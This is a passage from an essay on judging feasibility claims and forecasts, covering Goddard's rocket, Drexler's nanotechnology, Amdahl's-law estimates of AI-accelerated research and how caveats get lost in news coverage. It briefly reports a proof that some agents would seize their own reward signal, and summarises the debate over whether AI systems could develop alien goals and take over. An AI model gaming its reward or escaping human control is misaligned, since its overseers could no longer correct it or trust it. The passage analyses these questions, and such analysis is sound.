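An ordinary rocket has no realistic chance of escaping Earth, so a designer who knew only about fireworks would have been right to dismiss the idea. At the exhaust speed Goddard measured, escape becomes a difficult engineering problem. The required starting mass would be more than the calculated 106 kilograms, partly because a rocket also has to throw away its empty casings. If casings make up a tenth of the discarded mass, Goddard's version of the equation gives 179 kilograms.

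Goddard followed most of the rules of exploratory engineering decades before Drexler named it. He analysed an idealised rocket because the mathematics was manageable. Finding the flight that used the least fuel would have meant solving a new mathematical problem, since a rocket that climbs too fast wastes fuel on air resistance and one that climbs too slowly wastes it holding itself up. Instead, he divided the climb into short intervals and treated the acceleration in each as constant. This was enough because he only needed to show that a rocket could make the climb with a practical amount of fuel. He calculated that lifting one pound to 232 miles would require a starting mass of between 9.8 and 89.6 pounds.

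Goddard was less careful about how to build the rocket. A heavy steel chamber was no use in flight unless it could fire many charges in turn, like a machine gun. He thought it self-evident that such a reloading mechanism would work and did no experiments on it for the paper, yet he declared that his tests had settled every reasonable doubt. In 1921 he switched to liquid fuel. According to NASA's *95 Years Ago*, his first liquid-fuelled rocket rose 41 feet in 1926, and none of his rockets got above about 9,000 feet. He was right that rockets could leave the atmosphere, but too confident in his reloading design.

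### The Moon rocket and the vacuum

Near the end of the paper, Goddard calculated that a rocket could send a small mass beyond the Earth's gravity. Smithsonian Magazine's *Reaching Toward Space* describes the paper as a serious engineering study with a concluding remark about the Moon. News coverage focused on that remark. The Smithsonian Institution, which had paid for some of the research, mentioned the Moon in a press release, and on 12 January 1920 the Boston Herald's front page announced that the new rocket "May Hit Face Of The Moon". Eighteen people volunteered to go. Air & Space Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* says that newspapers sensationalised a strictly hypothetical exercise, and that Goddard never mentioned sending people.

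The next day, an editorial in the New York Times mocked Goddard for not knowing that a rocket needs "something better than a vacuum against which to react". In fact, a rocket moves because it pushes its exhaust backwards and the exhaust pushes it forwards, and outside air only hinders it. The editorial writer could have avoided the mistake without understanding this, because Goddard had fired his chambers in a vacuum and reported in the paper that the exhaust speeds were about the same as in air. The Times corrected the editorial on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 took off for the Moon. Popular Science's *New York Times to NASA* (2009) reproduces the correction.

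Another critic argued in a London paper, the Graphic, that friction with the air would make the rocket red-hot for most of the first hundred miles. Goddard replied in *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921) that the rocket would stay below 2,000 feet per second for the first 20 miles and reach its highest speeds only where there was practically no air. The critic had raised a real problem but hadn't checked whether the design already avoided it. Drexler warns against the same mistake in the extract on Farnam Street.

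Goddard's reply also lacked restraint. He hinted at other, confidential principles that would lead to results "sufficiently sensational to satisfy anyone". Nobody could check these claims, so readers had no reason to give them the credit that his published measurements deserved.

### Where the slow part sets the pace

The method is hard to apply directly to AI. Goddard could rely on Newton's laws, but we have no comparable theory for predicting what a neural network will be able to do after training. Muehlhauser and Hibbard tried to avoid this problem by studying agents with exact mathematical definitions. They describe a proof by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that some classes of agent would take control of their own reward signal instead of earning rewards as their designers intended. Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that their approach stretches Drexler's definition and that their models may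 not lead to useful designs.

But we can still use simple, well-understood calculations and see which assumptions decide the answer. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a research project ten times faster and doesn't affect the rest. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 8 hours for the faster work and 20 for the rest, or 28 in total. The whole project goes

1 / (0.8/10 + 0.2) = 3.6

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

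| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the rest | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 times | None | 2.7 |
| 80% | 10 times | None | 3.6 |
| 80% | 100 times | None | 4.8 |
| 80% | Unlimited | None | 5.0 |
| 80% | 10 times | 2 times | 5.6 |
| 90% | 10 times | None | 5.3 |

Doubling the speed of the slow fifth of the work helps more than making the other four-fifths instantaneous. To estimate how fast AI research could go, it is therefore more useful to look at the tasks AI does worst than at those it does best, which get most of the news coverage.

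The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing every kind of work in the same proportions, but they would do more of whatever had become faster. If code takes a tenth as long to write, a team might write three versions of a program instead of spending a week deciding which one to write. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if extra work of one kind is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes, and high if one kind can easily replace the other, as with butter and margarine. In a formula that Kwa uses in his note on Anthropic's code, the same 80% and tenfold speed-up give quite different results depending on the elasticity.

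| Elasticity of substitution | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8.2 |

So 3.6 is a lower bound, provided that the 80% and the tenfold speed-up are right.

Kwa argues that Anthropic's figures rule out an elasticity of zero, which would mean that researchers need coding and their other work in fixed proportion. If they used to spend half their time on code, even instant coding would let them at most double their other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. Anthropic's researchers merged eight times as much. The argument holds only if the extra code is worth writing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, and Kwa admits that people also write code they barely need because writing it is now so easy.

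### Whether researchers can replace computers

AI companies also need computing power to run experiments. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of AI progress is roughly

(speed of researchers)^0.55 × (amount of compute)^0.45.

If researchers become 3.6 times as fast and compute stays the same, progress only doubles. This formula assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute, so better researchers can always partly make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by running smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would soon run out of ways to do this. The next table compares the two elasticities, keeping Greenblatt's weights and a fixed amount of compute.

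| Speed of researchers | Pace of progress if the elasticity is 1 | Pace of progress if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 |

At 3.6 times, the difference is too small to distinguish from measurement error, but at 100 times it separates an intelligence explosion from a modest improvement. This is why people who agree about the present can disagree so much about the next few years. Tom Davidson thinks recent progress already rules out the most pessimistic view of bottlenecks, but the figures for 3.6 times suggest that a doubling of progress is weak evidence about what happens beyond it.

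Direct estimates haven't settled whether labour and compute can readily replace each other in AI research. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two models to data from four AI companies. Labour and compute were readily interchangeable in one model but not in the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier.

Kwa says that compute is tripling every year. On Greenblatt's formula, that would multiply the pace of progress by 1.6 each year even if researchers got no faster. A compute bottleneck therefore slows progress only as long as companies can't buy enough compute to remove it.

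### Splitting a forecast into steps

If a technology depends on several steps all succeeding, we can estimate the probability of each and multiply them. With six steps, the result is 26% if each is 80% likely to succeed, and 8% if each is 65% likely. Few people could say whether a step in an unfamiliar technology is 80% or 65% likely to succeed, yet the final answers differ by more than a factor of three.

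Splitting the forecast is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Joe Carlsmith, for instance, multiplied six probabilities to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. A critic can accept five of those probabilities and dispute the other.

But it is easy to get the wrong answer by judging each step separately. Each probability should be the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones have, and early success is often a good sign for what comes next. Suppose a project is equally likely to have an excellent team, which completes each step with a probability of 95%, or a poor one, which manages only 35%. Any single step, considered alone, is 65% likely. Multiplying six of these gives 8%, but the right answer is

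0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.35⁶ = 0.37.

A project that completes the first two steps almost certainly has the excellent team, and someone who still gives the third step a 65% chance has ignored this evidence.

In August 2015, the journalist and forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each and multiplied these to get 2%. But a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he seemed at the start, so 50% is too low for the fifth. Trump won the nomination, though one outcome can't prove that 2% was wrong.

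A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result, which makes the forecast too low. Goddard's reloading rocket might have failed at any of several steps, but its failure would not have been evidence about whether liquid fuel could work. Leaving out necessary steps makes the forecast too high, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal either mistake.

### Past forecasts as a guide

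Another approach is to ignore the details and ask how often similar claims have come true. The firm Arb Research scored the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding the ambiguous ones, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions came true, and about a quarter of Heinlein's.

That hit rate is better than one might expect from people who wrote about the distant future for a living, and a reason not to dismiss every bold forecast. But it depends on how generously the scorer judged the predictions, and including near-certain predictions inflates it.

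Deciding which past claims are similar is also hard. Someone assessing the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could compare it with Herbert Simon's predictions of the 1950s and 1960s, which came true decades late or not at all. They could also compare it with the forecasts of AI progress that Benjamin Todd examined, most of which underestimated its speed. The first comparison suggests a later date and the second an earlier one, so I would be suspicious of anyone who mentions only one.

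The most relevant base rate for feasibility claims would be the share of careful paper designs that later worked. It can't be estimated from the usual examples, because they are all successes.

### Grading the method behind a forecast

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a more detailed scheme for AI predictions in 2014. They sort predictions by what they claim, such as a date, a scenario or a plan, and by the method behind them, which determines which questions to ask. The method may be a causal model, which describes how one thing leads to another, or a non-causal model, such as a trend extended without explaining why it exists. It may also be a comparison with past cases, a philosophical argument or simply somebody's judgement.

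| Claim | Method | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| AI will soon complete month-long software tasks, because METR's trend continues | Non-causal model | What has driven the trend, and can it continue? |
| A superhuman AI researcher will arrive in early 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's full model | Causal model | Which assumptions produce the date? |
| AI has multiplied the output of Anthropic's staff by four, according to the company's staff survey of March 2026 | Expert judgement | Would the staff notice if they were wrong? |
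| AI will disappoint again, as it did after the 1960s | Comparison with past cases | Is the present case similar enough? |

Armstrong and his colleagues used research on when experts are reliable. Experts tend to do well if they face similar problems repeatedly, can divide them into parts, and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters have all these advantages, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 30 years has almost none of them. Armstrong and his colleagues therefore concluded that expert judgement about AI dates was poor, and they preferred explicit models.

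Volunteers checked predictions about 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. They judged fewer than half correct, whereas Kurzweil had put his own success rate at 86%. This gap is a good reason for someone other than the forecaster to assess predictions.

The scheme helps a reader decide how far to trust a method, but a bad method can still produce a true forecast. The timeline model that titotal criticised had serious faults, yet early dates remained possible. Armstrong and his colleagues demonstrated the scheme on five famous cases, so we can't tell whether the forecasts it rates highly come true more often.

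### Path, cost and date

The most common objection to exploratory engineering is that it can't predict when a technology will arrive, which is what people want to know. Drexler acknowledged this limit at a hearing in 1992, when Senator Al Gore asked him what to expect from molecular nanotechnology by 2010. He replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery behaves, but not how fast a research programme would overcome a series of challenges.

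In his Overcoming Bias post *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that physics allows advanced nanotechnology and calls Drexler one of his heroes. But he complains that Drexler later wrote as if it would arrive suddenly, and perhaps soon, without arguing for this. Hanson guessed in 2013 that the world had come 10% to 30% of the way in 27 years, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, his numbers give about 60 to 240 years, so even a sceptic's rough estimate includes dates within a lifetime. Freitas and Merkle, who are much keener on the technology, also warn readers not to confuse a glimpse of the summit with being close to it.

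Choosing designs because they are easy to analyse may make it harder to find a way to build the technology. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler says that soft nanomachines, which assemble themselves in a liquid, are fairly simple to make with present techniques but difficult to design, while hard, dry ones are simple to design but can't be made yet. An exploratory engineer will naturally study hard machines, because a stiff part is easier to calculate than a floppy protein. As a result, the most convincing calculations are about the machines furthest from anything in a laboratory.

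Knowing that a technology is feasible doesn't tell us what it will cost, either. Goddard's equation gives the fuel needed for each kilogram that leaves the Earth, but Congress couldn't have used it to calculate the price of Apollo.

### Unrefuted is not confirmed

Phoenix argues that a scientist who can't find a specific error in a design should say "I don't know" and let engineers try it. This is good advice for a scientist tempted to call the design impossible, and following it would have spared the New York Times an embarrassing mistake. But Phoenix goes further and says that any scientist who claims molecular manufacturing can't work is probably behaving improperly, since nobody has shown a substantial problem with it.

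The failure to find an error in a design is stronger evidence that the design is sound when more people have looked. Suppose a design is equally likely to be sound or to have a fatal flaw, and a careful reviewer has a 20% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. After one reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the design is sound rises only from 50% to 56%. After ten independent reviewers find nothing, it is 90%. Most scientists never read *Nanosystems* closely, so the lack of a known error in it is weaker evidence than its supporters suggest. Reviewers also cannot find a flaw that would appear only in an experiment.

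Rintamaki (2024) went through part of the book in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*. He concluded that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would not be as fast or strong as Drexler suggests, but that scientists had published only a handful of relevant experiments. The verdict is friendly, but if the machines might perform worse than the book says, its figures aren't lower bounds and Drexler's margins were too narrow, which is a serious criticism. Jones made a similar complaint about the friction estimates. In its 2006 review, the National Research Council also declined to treat such calculations as reliable predictions.

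### Who should spend time on it

Even a reader who accepts all of this may not have time to assess the proposal. Drexler acknowledged in *Nanosystems* that, in an ideal world, work of this kind would take only a tiny fraction of the effort that goes into science and engineering. Reviewers also have to ration their attention, and most ambitious proposals are not worth a month of an expert's time.

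Assessors can start with quick checks. If a proposal breaks a law of thermodynamics, they can reject it without reading further. Next, they can look for the step that everything else depends on and ask whether anyone has tested it. For Goddard's rocket, that was the exhaust speed, which he had measured. For the dry nanofactory, it is getting more than a few reactions to work reliably when a machine forces molecules together, which remains largely untested.

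A funder can also gather more information before deciding whether a technology is feasible. Open Philanthropy looked briefly at atomically precise manufacturing, Drexler's later name for his proposal, to help decide whether it deserved further research. It reported little consensus about whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive, if ever. Jones similarly suggested spending $2 million on preliminary studies instead of $50 million on the whole programme.

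### Between "true" and "nonsense"

A reviewer who has only two verdicts will sometimes have to choose a false one. Several others are available.

| Verdict | Grounds for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | It contradicts well-tested physics | A perpetual motion machine |
| Not ruled out | No known law forbids it, but nobody has a worked-out design | A machine that a novelist describes only by what it does |
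| Feasible on paper | Calculations support it, but the crucial steps are untested | The dry nanofactory |
| Feasible, with the crucial step shown | Somebody has tested the step most likely to fail | Goddard's high-altitude rocket in 1919 |
| Likely if a condition holds | There is also evidence about pace, money and motives | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development, in the AI Futures Project's view |

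People will disagree about how to classify a proposal. Jones might say that "feasible on paper" is too generous for the nanofactory, because he doubts some of the calculations. Parts of the same proposal can also differ in how feasible they are. Soft machines that work in a liquid are closer to existing chemistry than the dry factory is, though there is no reliable estimate of when either could be built.

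On 13 January 1920, the New York Times could have reported that Goddard's physics was sound, that he had tested his rocket chambers in a vacuum, and that nobody had yet built the reloading mechanism. It could have added that a flight to the Moon was possible in principle, at an unknown cost and date. All of this was true at the time, and most of it was in Goddard's paper.

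## How far are authors responsible for the distortion, and what can they do about it?

Goddard was partly responsible for the confusion about his rocket, because he ended a careful paper by discussing a flight to the Moon. Other authors have also complained "that is not what I said" about claims they had encouraged or profited from, and this complaint can be a poor defence even when it is accurate.

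### Bold in public, careful under pressure

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel called one version of this problem a "motte and bailey", after a type of medieval castle. People want to live in the bailey, the pleasant land around the castle's tower, but they can't hold it against a serious attack. When attacked, they retreat to the motte, a stone tower on a mound that is dark and damp but easy to defend. In the same way, people make a bold claim while nobody objects, retreat to a modest one when critics arrive, and return to the bold one when the critics have left.

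Scott Alexander, who helped to popularise the term "motte and bailey", gives the example of "reality is socially constructed" in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). It is true that people see the world through their society's categories, so one culture may call a shade blue and another green. The claim that the facts themselves depend on what a society believes is much bolder.

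Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of the code looks a little like this, since he limited it to particular companies only after the deadline. Whatever he intended, the broad version was better publicity for his company, which sells a coding tool.

Shackel applies the term "motte and bailey" to a body of claims rather than to one person's argument. Enthusiasts can therefore make the bold claims (the bailey) while more careful colleagues defend the modest ones (the motte), without anyone contradicting themselves. This is a fair criticism of a movement, but it is hard on a careful colleague who never wanted to make the bold claims.

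Critics can also invent the bailey by inflating a moderate claim into an extreme one, then calling it a retreat when the author repeats the moderate claim. A defender of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, faced this accusation and suggested asking whether the author would be satisfied if everyone accepted only the moderate claim, and whether the author's recommendations depend on the extreme one.

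Authors can recommend preparing for an early date without claiming to be sure of it. The AI Futures Project did this well in January 2026, when its members wrote that superintelligence "might be built soon", and that people should therefore be prepared. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage is worth buying at any probability of damage above 5%, so someone who gives an early date a 20% chance can still recommend it. By contrast, a founder whose money will run out in a year needs investors to believe that the product will probably be ready by then.

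### Whether critics may attack the popular version

Even if the author has done nothing wrong, critics may have a good reason to attack the popular version of a claim, because people act on it. Doctors prescribed opioids because of what they believed about the 1980 letter, regardless of what it reported. A critic who addressed only the letter itself would not have challenged that belief.

But refuting the slogan doesn't refute the author's original claim. Critics should say which version they are attacking and whether the original claim still holds. This often takes only a sentence, as it did when Gary Marcus criticised the conclusions people drew from METR's graph.

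Critics need to be more careful when they try to influence a decision about the original work. Richard Smalley's objection to robot fingers was a fair reply to a picture that grew out of Drexler's own robot arm, but it was little help to funders deciding whether to test the reactions in *Nanosystems*. An author who writes both a popular book and a technical one can't complain that critics answer the popular one, as long as the critics don't claim to have refuted the technical one.

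### Arguments with no agreed text

Critics sometimes can't find an agreed version of the argument they want to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and "no single text" that unifies it. They have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

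Barnett had met this problem before, in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023), where he asked effective altruists for the best single statement of their case so that he could respond to it. One person replied that he probably wouldn't find a satisfying one, because people disagreed too much about what they expected to happen, and suggested that he answer one thinker's view instead.

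In 2025 Barnett and his co-founders did roughly this, choosing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They objected that the book used parables where they wanted evidence. They said the chapter on why AI systems would develop alien goals contains an 800-word dialogue between two extraterrestrials and almost no research on real models.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts nothing testable about AI systems weaker than superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies trained today's chatbots to sound friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about their goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

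The lack of a shared text is the weaker complaint, because people can reach the same conclusion by different routes and a critic can answer them one at a time. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replied to the essay line by line and summarized the book's argument in a few sentences. According to that summary, researchers can't yet see why a model acts as it does. Training gives it goals that at best match what was rewarded, which may differ from what its developers wanted. Those goals would be unlikely to include human flourishing, and nobody has a good way to test a solution before it has to work.

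Critics can dispute each of these claims separately, as Barnett and colleagues do with some of them. For example, they argue that evolution could shape behaviour only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so developers should get much closer to what they train for.

However, an advocate who switches arguments whenever critics refute one is making the retreat Shackel described. Anyone who wants critics to represent them accurately has to say which argument they stand by.

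The charge about testing is harder to answer. S.K. replies that no known model could take over or survive without human help, so we wouldn't expect one to try even if the theory were right. A reader of the essay added that when researchers produce dangerous behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

How much today's friendly chatbots should count depends on how strongly each theory predicted them. Suppose someone gives the pessimists' theory a 50% chance, and thinks that chatbots would be this friendly with a probability of 99% if the theory is wrong. If the theory itself gives friendly chatbots a probability of 90%, her belief in it should fall only to

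0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 48%.

If the theory gives them a probability of 30%, her belief should fall to 23%. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore be right that friendly chatbots are weak evidence against it. But this defence is much more convincing from someone who gave the probability beforehand, and Barnett and colleagues say that the two have only explained the data afterwards. Optimists have the same obligation to say which behaviour in present models would count against their view.

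### Telling a distorted author from an evasive one

A reader can check the record to see whether the original version included the qualifier. A condition that appears only after a forecast has failed does more to shield the author from criticism than to keep readers from being misled, and Amodei's restriction to certain companies has this problem.

The qualifier's prominence also matters. An author who puts it in a footnote can truthfully say it was there, but many readers will have missed it. AI 2027 named the year in its title and put the qualifier in a footnote, so the footnote is only a partial defence.

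Almost all authors correct hostile exaggerations, so the most telling sign is whether they also correct exaggerations that help them. Alexander Turner corrected one when he removed "Provably" from the title of his explainer on power-seeking. Thomas Kwa wrote his METR note largely for people who draw stronger conclusions from METR's graph than the evidence supports.

These signs can mislead. Authors don't foresee every misreading, and when they correct an exaggeration that favors their own view, the correction rarely makes the news, so it is easy to miss. The same person can also do well once and badly later. Turner promised to soften his language, but later claimed more in his thesis than his theorem proved.

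It seems reasonable to hold authors responsible for misreadings they could have foreseen and easily prevented. By this standard, AI 2027 is partly to blame for the belief that its authors were confident about 2027. METR isn't to blame for the machine-generated summary that described its graph as a bar chart of hacking tasks. But Kwa expected METR's caveats to disappear whatever it did, and if he was right, authors could prevent very little. Researchers have tested some possible remedies.

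### A trial with press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent the researchers 312 press releases about health research just before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups.

For one group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For example, they suggested writing that wine "may increase" cancer risk if the study had found only a correlation, and that it "increases" the risk if the study was an experiment. For another group, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions. The control group received an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press officers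 could reject any suggestion. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group they came from.

| What the news story contained | Randomised groups, with and without the suggestion | Releases that did and did not contain it when issued |
|---|---|---|
| Headline that matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claim that matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
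| Statement about cause and effect | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the four-point difference in headlines was statistically significant. The differences in the last column are much larger, but they are correlations. Press officers who write carefully may, for example, work on subjects that journalists also treat carefully.

The randomised comparison was weak partly because many press officers had already become more careful, a change that *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* had also detected. Even without the suggestion, 82% of main claims in releases about observational studies were cautious, which left little room for improvement. With the suggestion, 91% were cautious.

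It had more effect on statements about cause and effect. The share of releases that contained one was 17% without the suggestion and 40% with it, a difference of 23 percentage points, and the difference in news stories was 5 points. If the releases caused the whole of that difference, putting a statement in a release raises the chance that a story will contain one by about

5 / 23 = 0.22, or 22 percentage points.

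This is close to the 20 points in the last column, which suggests that the correlation may be mostly causal. This check is rough, because the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

Press offices didn't seem to lose coverage by being cautious. Journalists picked up 55% of releases whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate claims. For the statements about cause and effect, the figures were 53% with the suggestion and 56% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

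Even when a release contained such a statement, four out of five stories left it out. Stories more often kept doubt that was expressed within the claim itself. For observational studies, 64% of stories made a cautious main claim when the release did, compared with 34% when it didn't. Authors should therefore probably put a qualifier in the main sentence where it fits, rather than adding a caveat further down. However, the trial covered only health research, and a forecast's condition may be harder to fit into a sentence than the word "may".

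### What readers understand by "likely"

Forecasters often express doubt with words such as "likely". According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person might take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. Official definitions differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that "likely" starts at 66% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 60% for NATO and 55% for US intelligence agencies.

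In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 people from an American university community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked them what probability the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the probability words, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

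| Term | IPCC definition | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Putting numbers in the sentences reduced the share of answers outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. Without the numbers, the median answer was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The wording may partly explain this, because the researchers had rewritten some of the sentences to include these terms. In one, they wrote that it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", a double negative that many people would find confusing.

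A later study of nearly 11,000 people, in 24 countries and 17 languages, compared words alone with words and numbers. Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that adding numbers raised the share of answers that fitted the definition from 19% to 37% for "very likely", and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". That is a large improvement, but most people still gave an answer outside the range printed in front of them.

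In every sample, people's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Vague words can therefore lead readers to underestimate a danger that scientists call very likely and overestimate one that they call very unlikely.

Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to fit how people already use the words. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from Americans' everyday usage and tested them on British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% that fitted the IPCC's.

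Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested where to put the numbers that define probability words. They showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the writers might have meant. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. An answer of 1–15% and an official range of 5–20% share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

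The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words, 39% when they also had a link to a table of definitions, and 40% when they could see the range by moving the mouse over the word. It was 66% when the range followed the word in brackets. Only 47% of the people given the link clicked on it. These results are discouraging for forecasters who put their probabilities in a footnote or on another page.

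Some analysts dislike giving numbers because a number can make a judgement look like a measurement. Wintle and colleagues cite a Canadian intelligence unit that included numbers in its reports from 2004 to 2011. Its members objected at first but got used to the practice.

People in all of these experiments had the original sentence in front of them, so the results don't show whether the numbers would be kept when someone repeats the claim. A range in brackets is short enough to repeat easily, but Pei and Jurgens found that news stories often make exact figures vaguer.

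### What forecasters have tried

AI forecasters have mostly relied on remedies that nobody seems to have tested. Two months after the AI Futures Project added its paragraph on uncertainty to AI 2027, three news outlets still implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The paragraph may have helped other readers, but there was no comparison group to show whether it did. The new default settings on the group's website stop people from mistaking Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's, but a visitor could now mistake Kokotajlo's for the whole group's.

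Kwa's note lists what METR's graph doesn't show, then the conclusions he still stands by, so someone checking a claim can see in one place what he does and doesn't defend. The note is less likely to reach people who never look for it, and headlines late in 2026 could still leave out the 50% success rate.

Authors can also put a qualifying word where people will copy it. If the label on a graph reads "length of software tasks" instead of "length of tasks", anyone who shares the graph also shares the fact that it covers only software.

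Authors can also choose a slogan that is still true when people remember nothing else. Toby Ord's "broad timelines" is an example, since someone who remembers only those two words won't expect him to name a year. "Developers Overestimate Speedup", the phrase METR rejected for its trial with programmers, would probably have held up better over time than "AI slows programmers". But such a slogan may be too dull to repeat, and then other people will supply their own.

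| Remedy | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|
| Numbers beside probability words | Several experiments show that readers understand the original better; none tested retellings |
| Cautious wording in the headline and main claim | A small effect on news headlines in a randomised trial, and larger correlations |
| A separate caveat in a press release | A strong correlation, but no clear effect in the randomised comparison |
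| A paragraph on uncertainty | None |
| A changed default display | None |
| One added word on a graph | None |
| A published list of non-claims | None |
| A slogan that stays true when shortened | None directly, though the press-release trial suggests that wording inside the claim survives better |

Testing the remedies at the bottom of the table would be fairly cheap. The AI Futures Project could show half of its visitors the present introduction to AI 2027 and the other half a version with the authors' medians in the first sentence, then ask them all when the authors thought superintelligence would probably arrive. If the new version reduced the share who got this wrong from 50% to 40%, a test with about 400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The project could also ask the same people to summarise the forecast in one sentence, to see whether they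 pass the qualifier on.
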